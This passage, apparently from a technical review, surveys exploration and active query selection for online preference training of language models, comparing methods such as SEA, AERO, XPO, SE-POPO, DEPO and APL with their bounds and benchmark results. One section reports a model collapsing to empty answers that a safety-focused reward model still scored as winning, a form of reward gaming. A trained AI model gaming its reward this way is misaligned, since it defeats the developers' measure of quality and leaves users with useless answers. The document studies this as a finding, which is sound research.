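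Ji and colleagues set the threshold $\Gamma$ so that, whenever APPO skips a query, the reward of its chosen response is less than $\Delta$ below the best. Since $\Delta$ is the smallest possible gap in reward between a best and a suboptimal response, the chosen response must be one of the best, and the skipped round adds no regret. The total number of queries stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But to set the threshold, the developer must either know $\Delta$ in advance or try several values.

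ADPO can't compute this uncertainty for a neural network, so it uses the implicit-reward margin instead. If the margin is below 1.5, the algorithm uses the oracle's label. If it is larger, the algorithm uses the policy's predicted winner as the label. Ji and colleagues tested this starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, on a fixed dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs, so the experiment tests which labels to request, not which responses to generate.

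ADPO used 32,000 of the 62,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six academic benchmarks. Ordinary DPO averaged 58.66 with all the labels and 58.60 after 35,700, and the starting model averaged 57.29. These scores are good evidence that DPO didn't need all the labels, but they only weakly support the claim that ADPO chose the right ones. ADPO's advantage comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where it scored 45.5 and DPO scored 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0.

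The policy's own labels also seem to matter more than the selection of pairs. When Ji and colleagues discarded the confident pairs instead of self-labelling them, the average fell to between 58.4 and 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 queries. Self-labelling only reinforces rankings the policy already has, and it can make the policy worse. With a threshold of 1.0, ADPO used only 16,000 queries, but its score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4.

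### Skipping queries when the ensemble agrees

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, combine query skipping with SEA's ensemble and train online. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward heads votes for the one it scores highest. If $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the vote entropy is

$$\mathrm{VE}(x)=-\sum_j\hat p_j\log\hat p_j.$$

The score is 0 if all the heads choose the same response, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 3.0 if each chooses a different one. In every batch of 128 prompts, AERO uses Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, to find the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, so the share of queries can vary from batch to batch.

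AERO sends prompts with high vote entropy to the oracle. It picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by the variance of the reward gap across heads. For the remaining prompts, the ensemble labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident. As in SEA, these labels train the policy but not the heads. The first eight batches all go to the oracle, because untrained heads disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

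Vote entropy can be high even when it doesn't matter which response wins. For example, twenty heads may split their votes between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." AERO partly corrects for this by rejecting pairs that look like ties to the individual heads. It averages the entropy of the heads' predictions and rejects a pair if the average exceeds 0.6, which for a single head means a predicted probability between 0.29 and 0.71. It therefore rejects a pair with predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 but keeps one with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whose average entropy is 0.45. However, it also rejects a pair when two heads predict reward gaps of -0.5 and 0.5, even though they disagree about which response is better. Removing the filter made only a modest difference in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

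The table gives each method's final score on AlpacaEval after length correction, with the number of oracle queries in brackets.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

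AERO used less than half as many queries as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its scores were about equal to SEA's on the Llama models and higher on Qwen. The 8-billion-parameter results come from one run each. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, these models had similar style-corrected scores, with 17.2% for AERO, 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% for the model before preference training.

A control experiment shows that vote entropy selects useful prompts. Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Over three runs with the smallest model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every query budget the two methods shared.

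AERO's automatic threshold is less convincing. In single runs that sent a fixed share of prompts to the oracle, sending only the 15% with the highest vote entropy gave a 66% win rate against the starting model after 10,400 queries. The automatic threshold reached about 64% after 27,000. The same reward model supplied the training labels and judged these win rates, so an independent judge might give different results. If the result holds, AERO still uses far more queries than it needs.

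The heads of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong label. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the labels that the ensemble had supplied for pairs AERO had selected for confidence, and the oracle agreed with 76.4% of them. The oracle was deterministic, so randomness in its answers can't explain the mistakes. Skipping the query is especially harmful in these cases, because the oracle's answer would have corrected an error that the uncertainty estimate couldn't detect.

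Skipping queries saves labels but uses more computation. Over three runs of the smallest model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 queries, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 queries for online DPO. That is about three extra GPU-seconds for each query saved, which is worthwhile if people supply the labels but much less clearly so if a small reward model does.

### Selection can't find what the policy never writes

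SEA, AERO, and the algorithm by Asghari and colleagues all choose among responses from the current policy, so they can pick out a rare response only if the policy generates it.

In the two-response problem from Xie and colleagues, with $\beta=0.01$, passive sampling can take about 134,000 queries, on average, to produce the better response once. Drawing 20 candidates per prompt and always selecting the better response when it appears reduces this to about 13,400 prompts. That is a tenfold gain, but the number of prompts still grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is halved and the better response's reference probability falls accordingly from $e^{-12.5}$ to $e^{-25}$, the method with 20 candidates needs about 3.6 billion prompts.

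Until the better response appears, all 20 candidates are the same, and every ensemble member predicts a tie. The measured uncertainty is therefore zero, even though the learner has no data on the better response. SEA's labels from individual heads can help the policy generate more responses of the kind some head favours, but only after one has appeared among the candidates.

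## Adding optimism to the training objective

Optimism changes which responses the policy generates, so it can lead a learner to responses that would never be among the candidates for pair selection. An optimistic learner considers the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, picks the one that gives its best policy the highest score, and then follows that policy.

Xie and colleagues give the standard argument for optimism. The learner earns a high reward if the favourable reward function is right, and otherwise the next comparisons count against that function and improve the learner's estimates. In the earlier example, where an everyday analogy is probably worse but might be better, an optimistic learner tries the analogy in every round until the verdicts make a high reward implausible, whereas Thompson sampling starts by trying it in only 20% of rounds.

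Searching through all plausible reward functions is impractical, so the learner adds a bonus to the reward-fitting objective instead. If $\ell(r)$ is the log-probability of the observed labels under the reward function $r$, the learner chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\Big\{\ell(r)+\alpha\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r)\Big\}.$$

Here $J_\beta(\pi;r)$ is the usual KL-penalised objective with $r$ as the reward, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism.

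### Why the bonus needs a calibration policy

As written, this bonus has no effect on the policy. Adding 10 to every reward raises the best attainable objective by 10 but leaves all the predicted win probabilities unchanged, so the learner can increase the bonus by raising all rewards equally. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that training with this bonus under a KL penalty gives the same policies as training without it.

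The remedy is to measure the objective relative to the average reward of some fixed policy, called the calibration policy. If this is the reference policy, the bonus takes a simple form. In the equation behind DPO, which expresses $r$ through its optimal policy $\pi_r$, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is also the best attainable objective on prompt $x$. Averaging that equation over reference responses and rearranging gives

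$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the most that any policy could gain over the reference policy's average reward. It rises exactly when $\pi_r$ gives reference responses a lower average log-probability. Optimism about improving on the reference policy therefore means making that policy's usual responses less likely.

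### One extra term in DPO

XPO, the algorithm by Xie and colleagues, adds this term to online DPO. With $\tilde y_i$ for the response that the reference policy contributes to each pair, the next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The first sum lowers the probability of the sampled reference responses, whether they won or lost. The second is the DPO loss on all comparisons so far.

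An earlier example shows the effect. The reference policy gives response B a probability of 0.001 and response A the rest, and $\beta=0.1$. The learner considers only two reward functions, one in which B is better by 1 and one in which A is better by 1. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.043 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second. With $\alpha=0.1$, training goes as follows.

1. The learner starts from the reference policy, so the oracle almost certainly compares A with A. The verdict fits both reward functions equally well.
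2. The optimism term is $0.1\times\log0.043=-0.31$ for the policy that favours B and about 0 for the other. The learner adopts the policy that favours B, so the oracle probably compares B with A in the next round. A passive learner that broke the tie in favour of A would wait about 11 million rounds for this comparison.
3. If B wins, the DPO loss also favours that policy, and the learner keeps it. If B loses, the DPO loss favours the other policy by 1, which outweighs an optimism term of $-0.63$, so the learner switches to A.
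4. The optimism term keeps growing with each reference response. After two more comparisons of A with A it reaches $-1.25$, which outweighs B's single loss, and the learner tries B again.

An unlucky verdict therefore doesn't eliminate B for long. But the same mechanism wastes queries if B is worse. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, the learner would keep comparing B with A in about 68% of rounds, compared with about 0.7% at $\alpha=0.001$.

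### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues choose an $\alpha$ that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

In this bound, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from the $T$ rounds, $R$ is the range of the true rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is one of the candidates, that $\beta$ times every candidate's log-ratio to the reference policy stays between $-V$ and $V$, and that the learner minimises the objective exactly.

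The coverability $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution $\mu$ could cover the responses of all candidate policies:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_\mu\max_{\pi,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

In the two-response problem, the coverability coefficient is at most 2 because $\mu$ can give each response probability one half, however rarely the reference policy generates B. This is how XPO avoids the factor exponential in $1/\beta$ that plain online DPO can't avoid.

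For language, coverability could be as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful only if the candidate policies have a lot in common. The objective is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ approaches 0, when exploration matters most.

XPO's developers tested it in three large rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval after length correction, compared with 27.3% for the same recipe with $\alpha=0$. They warn that a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points.

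Two other papers proposed similar methods at about the same time. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM, 2024) derives nearly the same extra term from a two-level reward-fitting problem, but has no guarantee on the number of queries. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO, 2024) allows other calibration policies and reverses the bonus for offline data, which makes the learner pessimistic. VPO also draws both responses from the current policy, and Xie and colleagues note that its guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL coefficient.

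Li, Oh and Li compared SELM, XPO and VPO with iterative DPO by measuring how often each method's final policy beat its starting model. With a Llama starting model, the win rates were 73.1% for DPO, 74.2% for SELM, 72.4% for XPO and 71.6% for VPO. With a Mistral starting model, they were 78.4% for DPO, 77.6% for SELM, 79.7% for XPO and 78.6% for VPO. None of the three had a higher win rate than DPO on both models.

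### Why a weak opponent is a problem

The factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's bound means the number of queries grows as $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 when the reward range $R$ is 1 and about 490 million when it is 5. Chen and colleagues trace this growth to the lopsided pairs described earlier, which XPO produces when the reference policy's response is much worse than the new one.

The proofs must convert errors in predicted win probabilities into errors in rewards, which multiplies the errors by about 22,000 when the reward gap is 10.

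Chen and colleagues propose SE-POPO, an algorithm that changes both the bonus and the opponent. Its bonus is optimistic about the chance of beating a particular opponent, instead of about the reward. The algorithm runs in blocks of rounds, each using the same subroutine, POPO. The first opponent is the reference policy, and after each block, a policy learned in that block becomes the new opponent.

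The proof rests on a lemma about the best response $y^*$, the learner's response $y$ and the opponent's response $y'$. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

$$r^*(x,y^*)-r^*(x,y)\le20R\,\big[P^*(y^*\succ y'\mid x)-P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The multiplier is now proportional to $R$ instead of exponential in it. If the reward of $y$ exceeds that of $y'$ by more than 1, the lemma doesn't apply, but the learner has already improved on its opponent and can replace that opponent. About $R$ blocks are enough to bring the opponent close to the best response.

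The bound on the number of queries grows as $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in reward. Even at $R=5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that $\beta$ is very small.

Computing the full bonus would require fresh responses at every gradient step. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the part that needs them and maximise

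$$\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\Big)$$

on the opponent's responses, alongside the DPO objective. Like XPO's term, this makes the opponent's responses less likely. But the sigmoid flattens out, so the pressure fades once a response's implicit reward is well below zero, whereas XPO's logarithm keeps pushing with the same weight.

In a three-round experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval after length correction, XPO 38.2% and iterative DPO 36.1%. Better exploration can't explain all of the reported differences. When the training reward model judged answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was already 80.0% after the first round, compared with 78.1% for DPO, although the bonus had not yet influenced which responses the oracle compared. SE-POPO's answers were also about 9% longer. After the third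 round, its lead in the reward model's judgments was only 1.1 points.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues varied only the choice of opponent. They ran two versions of iterative DPO, one with both responses from the current policy and the other with one response from the reference policy. After three rounds, the first version beat the starting model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%.

### Matching the opponent to the bonus

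Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids a weak opponent, but it can fail in another way once the learner is optimistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this failure and a related one on problems with one prompt and three responses.

Their example against VPO has a response A with reward 1 and responses B and C with reward 0. The reference policy writes each a third of the time, and the calibration policy mostly writes A. VPO's bonus favours reward functions in which other responses are much better than A, so its policy avoids A until comparisons with A show otherwise. But both responses in each comparison come from this policy, so the oracle keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about A. With probability at least 16%, the objective stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{R/\beta}$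 rounds, or about 11,000 rounds at $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

The example against the pairing in XPO and SELM gives response A a reward of 0, B a reward of $R$ and C a reward of $R-2$. The reference policy almost always writes A. With $R=10$, B beats A in 99.995% of comparisons and C beats A in 99.966%, so the learner typically sees both win every time and treats them as equal. At $\beta=0.1$, splitting its output between them lowers the KL-regularized objective by about 0.93. Comparing B directly with C would quickly show that B is better, because B wins 88% of the time.

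The general result for this second case has weak constants, giving only a 1/64 chance of a shortfall of at least 0.01. But the shortfall can last for up to $\tfrac12e^R$ rounds if the reference policy produces B and C rarely enough. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which contains a factor exponential in $R$.

Li and Yan's alternative updates the calibration policy in every round. The learner chooses a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ using an optimistic estimate of its improvement over the current policy $\pi_t$. The next query compares a response from each policy, so it tests the same reward difference that led the learner to choose $\pi_{t+1}$. The policy used for comparison also improves as the learner does.

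They prove that the KL-regularised regret grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

with other factors that are polynomial in the reward range and the number of responses. The bound also has a factor $\kappa^\beta$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the reference policy favours worse responses over clearly better ones. Over a million rounds, the main term is about 1,400 at $\beta=0.1$ and 10,000 at $\beta=1$, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. Li and Yan conjecture that slower growth in $T$ is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factors.

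The analysis covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, so the result has little direct application to language. Comparing the current policy with the previous one is easy to do in other settings. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) makes the same comparison, adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and allows penalties other than the KL divergence.

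### A bonus computed from past comparisons

XPO's term lowers the probability of a reference response with the same weight whether the oracle has judged hundreds of similar responses or none. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that bonuses ignoring past coverage let a policy abandon a promising kind of response after a few early judgments and leave the mistake uncorrected for many rounds. Their method, DEPO, records which differences between responses the oracle has already judged.

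DEPO represents each response by averaging the last-layer outputs of the frozen starting model over the response's tokens and reducing the result to 512 numbers. For a pair whose vectors differ by $\psi$, it uses the same measure of uncertainty as APPO:

$$b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},$$

where $V_t$ sums up past comparisons as APPO's $\Sigma$ does, and $\gamma_t$ sets the scale. DEPO adds $b_t$ to the estimated reward gap when it calculates the chance of beating the opponent. For a response that seems 1 worse than its opponent, the estimated chance is 27%. With $b_t=2$ the optimistic estimate is 73%, but with $b_t=0.1$ it is only 29%.

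Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds on preference regret. In general, the regret from exploration grows as $d\sqrt T$. If each round's comparisons cover every feature direction with strength at least $\gamma$, it grows as $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$. Their assumption that $\psi$ has length at most 1 forces $\gamma\le1/d$, so the second expression is never smaller than the first, although they present it as an improvement. Both bounds also have a factor exponential in the reward scale.

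The experiments are more favourable. The table gives results after three rounds. The first two rows use an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the others use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with an oracle that picks whichever program passes more tests.

| Measure | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 41.6% |
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.5% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
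| Easy coding problems solved | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Medium coding problems solved | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Hard coding problems solved | 8.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 9.7% |

DEPO's comparisons were also more varied. Ten feature directions accounted for 59% of the variation between paired responses, compared with 69% for DPO. DEPO's lead over POPO on held-out prompts is within the reported margins of about half a point on each score. Its leads on easy and medium coding problems are larger, but Zhang and colleagues give no margins for them. The Llama scores for the older methods are almost identical to those that Chen and colleagues had published, so they add little independent evidence.

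It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. DEPO's practical objective, like SE-POPO's, avoids fresh sampling and applies a sigmoid to past opponent responses. Zhang and colleagues scale $b_t$ to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the pair's gradient weight by at most 2%. DEPO's printed formula also has the opposite sign from SE-POPO's, so it would make the opponent's responses more likely. With SE-POPO's sign, a larger $b_t$ would protect uncertain responses from being made less likely, which fits the stated aim better.

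The results depend heavily on the weight of the bonus. Doubling the weight lowered the win rate on held-out prompts from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's. Cutting it to a tenth of its original value gave a win rate of 72.2% and a much lower average reward than DPO's, even though such a small bonus should leave training close to DPO.

### How optimism differs from pair selection

Pair selection doesn't change the policy's training objective, so in the two-response problem it can't help until the policy happens to generate the better response. An exact version of XPO makes that response common after one round, because it lowers the probability of the only familiar response, which raises the probability of the other.

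The extra term specifies only which responses should become rarer. The probability they lose can move to many other responses, and in language most of those are useless. In the exact algorithm, the candidate reward functions limit which responses can replace them, but a network trained with a few gradient steps has no such safeguard. One side effect is longer answers, which Chen and colleagues saw with both XPO and SE-POPO and attribute to the exploration term.

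There is some evidence that a bonus helps when good responses are rare. Li, Oh and Li removed mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve within two attempts, then trained the model on the remaining 12,000. With DPO, the model found a correct answer within sixteen attempts on 23.2% of problems from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. With three versions of their bonus, which also makes familiar responses less likely, it did so on 28.2% to 29.5%.

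Adding optimism to the objective makes the trained policy fit the oracle's preferences less well than it could. XPO lowers the probability of a reference response even when the oracle preferred it. Li, Oh and Li reduce this problem by applying their bonus only to responses the oracle rejected.

The distortion is also hardest to justify at the end of training. In a three-round experiment, the bonus can improve the data for the second and third rounds, but optimism in the last update only changes the final policy, because no comparisons follow it. A developer could reasonably set $\alpha$ to zero for that update.

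## What experiments have measured

Three studies measured how many labels deliberate exploration saves, and their results differ. One reports 2 to 5 times fewer queries than passive online DPO, and another reports more than 10 times fewer labels than offline RLHF. The third found no consistent gain over random pairs.

### Summaries from small models

Liu and colleagues published the earliest of the three in November 2024. Previous tests of exploring methods had used only a few large rounds, so the team built software that could update the policy after every batch. Their experiments took about two years of computing time on a single A100 graphics processor (GPU).

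Liu and colleagues used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already dated in 2024, that had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to summarise Reddit posts. Each run had 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 queries. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the oracle and always chose the summary it scored higher. The same reward model then scored the trained policy's summaries against reference summaries. Every experiment was run with three random seeds.

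SEA, an ensemble-based method, beat both offline and passive online training at all three model sizes, whether the policy was trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC. With DPO, it needed 2 to 5 times fewer queries than passive online training to reach the same win rates. SEA's ensemble labels about 30% of the training pairs itself, so the policy trains on about 1.4 times as many pairs for the same number of queries. These extra pairs alone are unlikely to explain the whole saving.

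The team also tested two earlier exploration methods, with less success. Active preference learning (APL), which selects queries using only the DPO policy's entropy and implicit rewards, needed far fewer queries than online DPO at 1 billion parameters. Its advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters it performed almost the same as online DPO. XPO, which adds an optimism term to the DPO loss, performed slightly better than online DPO at 1 billion parameters and worse at the larger sizes.

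This comparison may favour SEA, because Liu and colleagues tuned SEA's regularisation weight but ran APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers. The lack of tuning could matter for XPO, because the later experiments on DEPO showed that results can depend heavily on the weight of an exploration bonus.

SEA's advantage also depended on the loss. At 1 billion parameters, offline training reached a win rate of about 70% with DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, but SEA improved much more with DPO than with the other two.

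### Which parts of SEA helped

Liu and colleagues removed parts of SEA and retrained the 1-billion-parameter model with DPO to find out where the gain came from. Passive sampling did worst. Choosing pairs with the ensemble did better, and also training the policy on the ensemble's own labels did best. The order was the same when each system generated several answers at test time and used its reward models to pick one.

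Liu and colleagues also tested a version that trained the reward models but never updated the policy. It follows *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which had found that efficient exploration greatly reduced the number of queries needed to train a reward model. Liu and colleagues' version stopped improving once its reward models had converged, because it could only pick among answers from the original policy.

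The ablation shows that SEA's way of choosing pairs helps even without the extra labels, but not that uncertainty is the reason. SEA's first response is the one a reward head ranks highest among 20 candidates, so the policy also trains on better responses than passive sampling would supply. A useful control would pick pairs from the same 20 candidates using a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty.

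### A different winner for each goal

Liu and colleagues then compared three rules for choosing pairs, again at 1 billion parameters: SEA's rule for serving users, its rule for paid labels, and a rule based only on uncertainty, not quality.

During training, the rule for serving users produced the best responses and the pure-uncertainty rule produced the worst. But for a given number of queries, the rule for paid labels trained the best policy, followed by the pure-uncertainty rule and then the rule for serving users. A developer who judged the rules by the responses they showed the oracle would therefore have chosen the one that trained the policy least efficiently.

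When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the judge, the learning curves became noisier and the two older methods, APL and XPO, reversed their order. APL learned quickly at first, but online DPO overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished ahead of online DPO. SEA did best with both judges.

### A tenfold saving over offline RLHF

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported a larger saving with a more capable model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. They compared offline RLHF, periodic RLHF, online RLHF with random pairs, and a version of online RLHF that explores by querying the most disputed pair. They measured each trained policy's win rate against the starting model.

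The exploring version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000, which is the basis for the claim that it is more than ten times as efficient.

The tenfold figure combines the gains from online learning and exploration. Asghari and colleagues call each gain enormous but don't report a separate multiple for either. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the plot shows that periodic and plain online RLHF improve on offline RLHF but don't match the version with exploration.

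A separate figure would require the number of labels $n$ at which plain online RLHF matches offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The total gain is then the product of two factors:

$$\frac{200{,}000}{20{,}000}=\frac{200{,}000}{n}\times\frac{n}{20{,}000}.$$

The first factor on the right is the gain from online learning and the second is the gain from exploration. If $n$ were 100,000, online learning would account for a factor of 2 and exploration for a factor of 5. If $n$ were 40,000, the factors would be 5 and 2. Both splits fit the reported order of the algorithms, so we can infer little from the tenfold figure about how much better uncertain pairs are than random ones.

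### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would need 1,000 times fewer labels than offline RLHF if it had a million labels to learn from. Nobody has run that experiment. The prediction comes from fitting a curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each algorithm. Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The win rate is 50% when $n=a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows. A larger $b$ means a faster approach.

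To find the gain at $n$ labels, we set the exploring curve equal to the offline curve and solve for the number of labels $m$ that offline RLHF would need:

$$m=a_{\mathrm{off}}\Big(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{exp}}}\Big)^{b_{\mathrm{exp}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}}.$$

The gain $m/n$ therefore grows as $n$ to the power $b_{\mathrm{exp}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}-1$. If the gain is about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, $b_{\mathrm{exp}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}$ must be about 2.2.

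A small error in either fitted exponent can change this forecast severalfold, because the forecast depends on their ratio. If the ratio were 1.8, with the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The offline curve also has to be extrapolated to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment, to match the exploring algorithm at a million. The fitted curve assumes that offline RLHF would keep improving towards a 100% win rate over that whole range. Aouad and colleagues' work on fixed datasets suggests that it might slow down much earlier, which would make the gain in labels more than thousandfold. But the exploring algorithm could also level off, perhaps because a 9-billion-parameter model can only improve so much, and the gain would then be smaller.

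### Random pairs as the baseline

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a paper for a workshop on ideas that fail in practice. They compared APL with random pair selection in online DPO on four models: Gemma (2 billion parameters), Llama (3 billion), and two Qwen models (1.7 and 7 billion).

The training prompts came from three datasets of 10,000 examples each, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each run made 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labelled pairs. The judges included DeBERTa, an old and weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model and the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.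 They ran every experiment with three seeds.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. APL had the higher rate in the other 10. On general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with random pairs won 53% to 58% of comparisons with its starting point, depending on the size of the GPT-5 judge. With APL it won 49% to 52%, so training had hardly improved it.

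The table shows some of the more informative cases.

| Dataset and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma, 2 billion | 54.9% | 75.9% | -9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma, 2 billion | 78.9% | 97.4% | -12.35 | -0.39 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 97.9% | 96.7% | -5.33 | -2.07 |
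| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama, 3 billion | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | -9.42 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen, 7 billion | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

### Rising win rates and falling ability

The third row of the table shows why a win rate can mislead. The Qwen model trained on random pairs won 98% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, but its benchmark accuracy fell by more than 5 points. The drop was similar in all three runs, so one bad seed doesn't explain it.

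In a run with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the model's sampled answers averaged 206 characters before training. After 200 updates, 10 of 16 were empty, and after 500 all 16 were. Judged by Beaver, the trained model still beat the starting model more than 70% of the time. Empty answers may have scored well because Beaver specialises in safety and an empty answer can't be harmful.

### When selection prevented a collapse

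Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of APL. On the harmlessness data, Gemma sometimes suddenly lost ability under random selection, while the APL runs stayed close to their starting accuracy (first two rows of the table). They conclude that APL may reduce the variance between runs when training is fragile, though they don't think this justifies its overhead.

These cases account for most of APL's apparent successes. APL beat random selection by more than 5 points of win rate in five of the 27 combinations, and in all five the random runs had standard deviations of about 20 points or more across seeds. Random selection led by more than 5 points in nine combinations, and the APL runs were similarly unstable in only one of those.

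However, the evidence that APL prevents collapse is weak. Benchmark accuracy swings widely in six combinations for random selection and three for APL. The size of the swings suggests that one of the three runs collapsed in each of these combinations, which would make six collapses in 81 runs with random selection and three in 81 runs with APL. If both methods were equally likely to collapse, random selection would still account for at least six of the nine collapses about 25% of the time. All three APL collapses occurred on general instructions, where random selection also had three, so any protection APL gave on the harmlessness data did not extend to general instructions.

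### The cost of selecting

APL took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, because it generates and scores a pool of candidates before choosing any. Oh and colleagues emphasise this twentyfold difference.

Whether the extra computation matters depends on how much a label costs. If each cycle labels a batch of 64 pairs, selection adds about 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label. That is close to the three extra GPU-seconds that AERO uses for each query it saves, and it would be a small amount of computation to use to avoid a human comparison. But APL saved no labels in these experiments, so any extra computation was wasted.

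### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Gemma, 9 billion | Gemma, Llama and Qwen, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Prompts | Reddit posts to summarise | A broad mixture | Harmlessness, helpfulness, general instructions |
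| Labels per run | Up to 50,000 | Up to 200,000 | About 10,000 |
| Basis for choosing pairs | 20 reward heads | An ensemble of 100 | The policy's entropy and implicit rewards |
| Main baseline | Passive online DPO | Offline RLHF | Online DPO with random pairs |
| Reported saving | 2 to 5 times | More than 10 times | None that is consistent |

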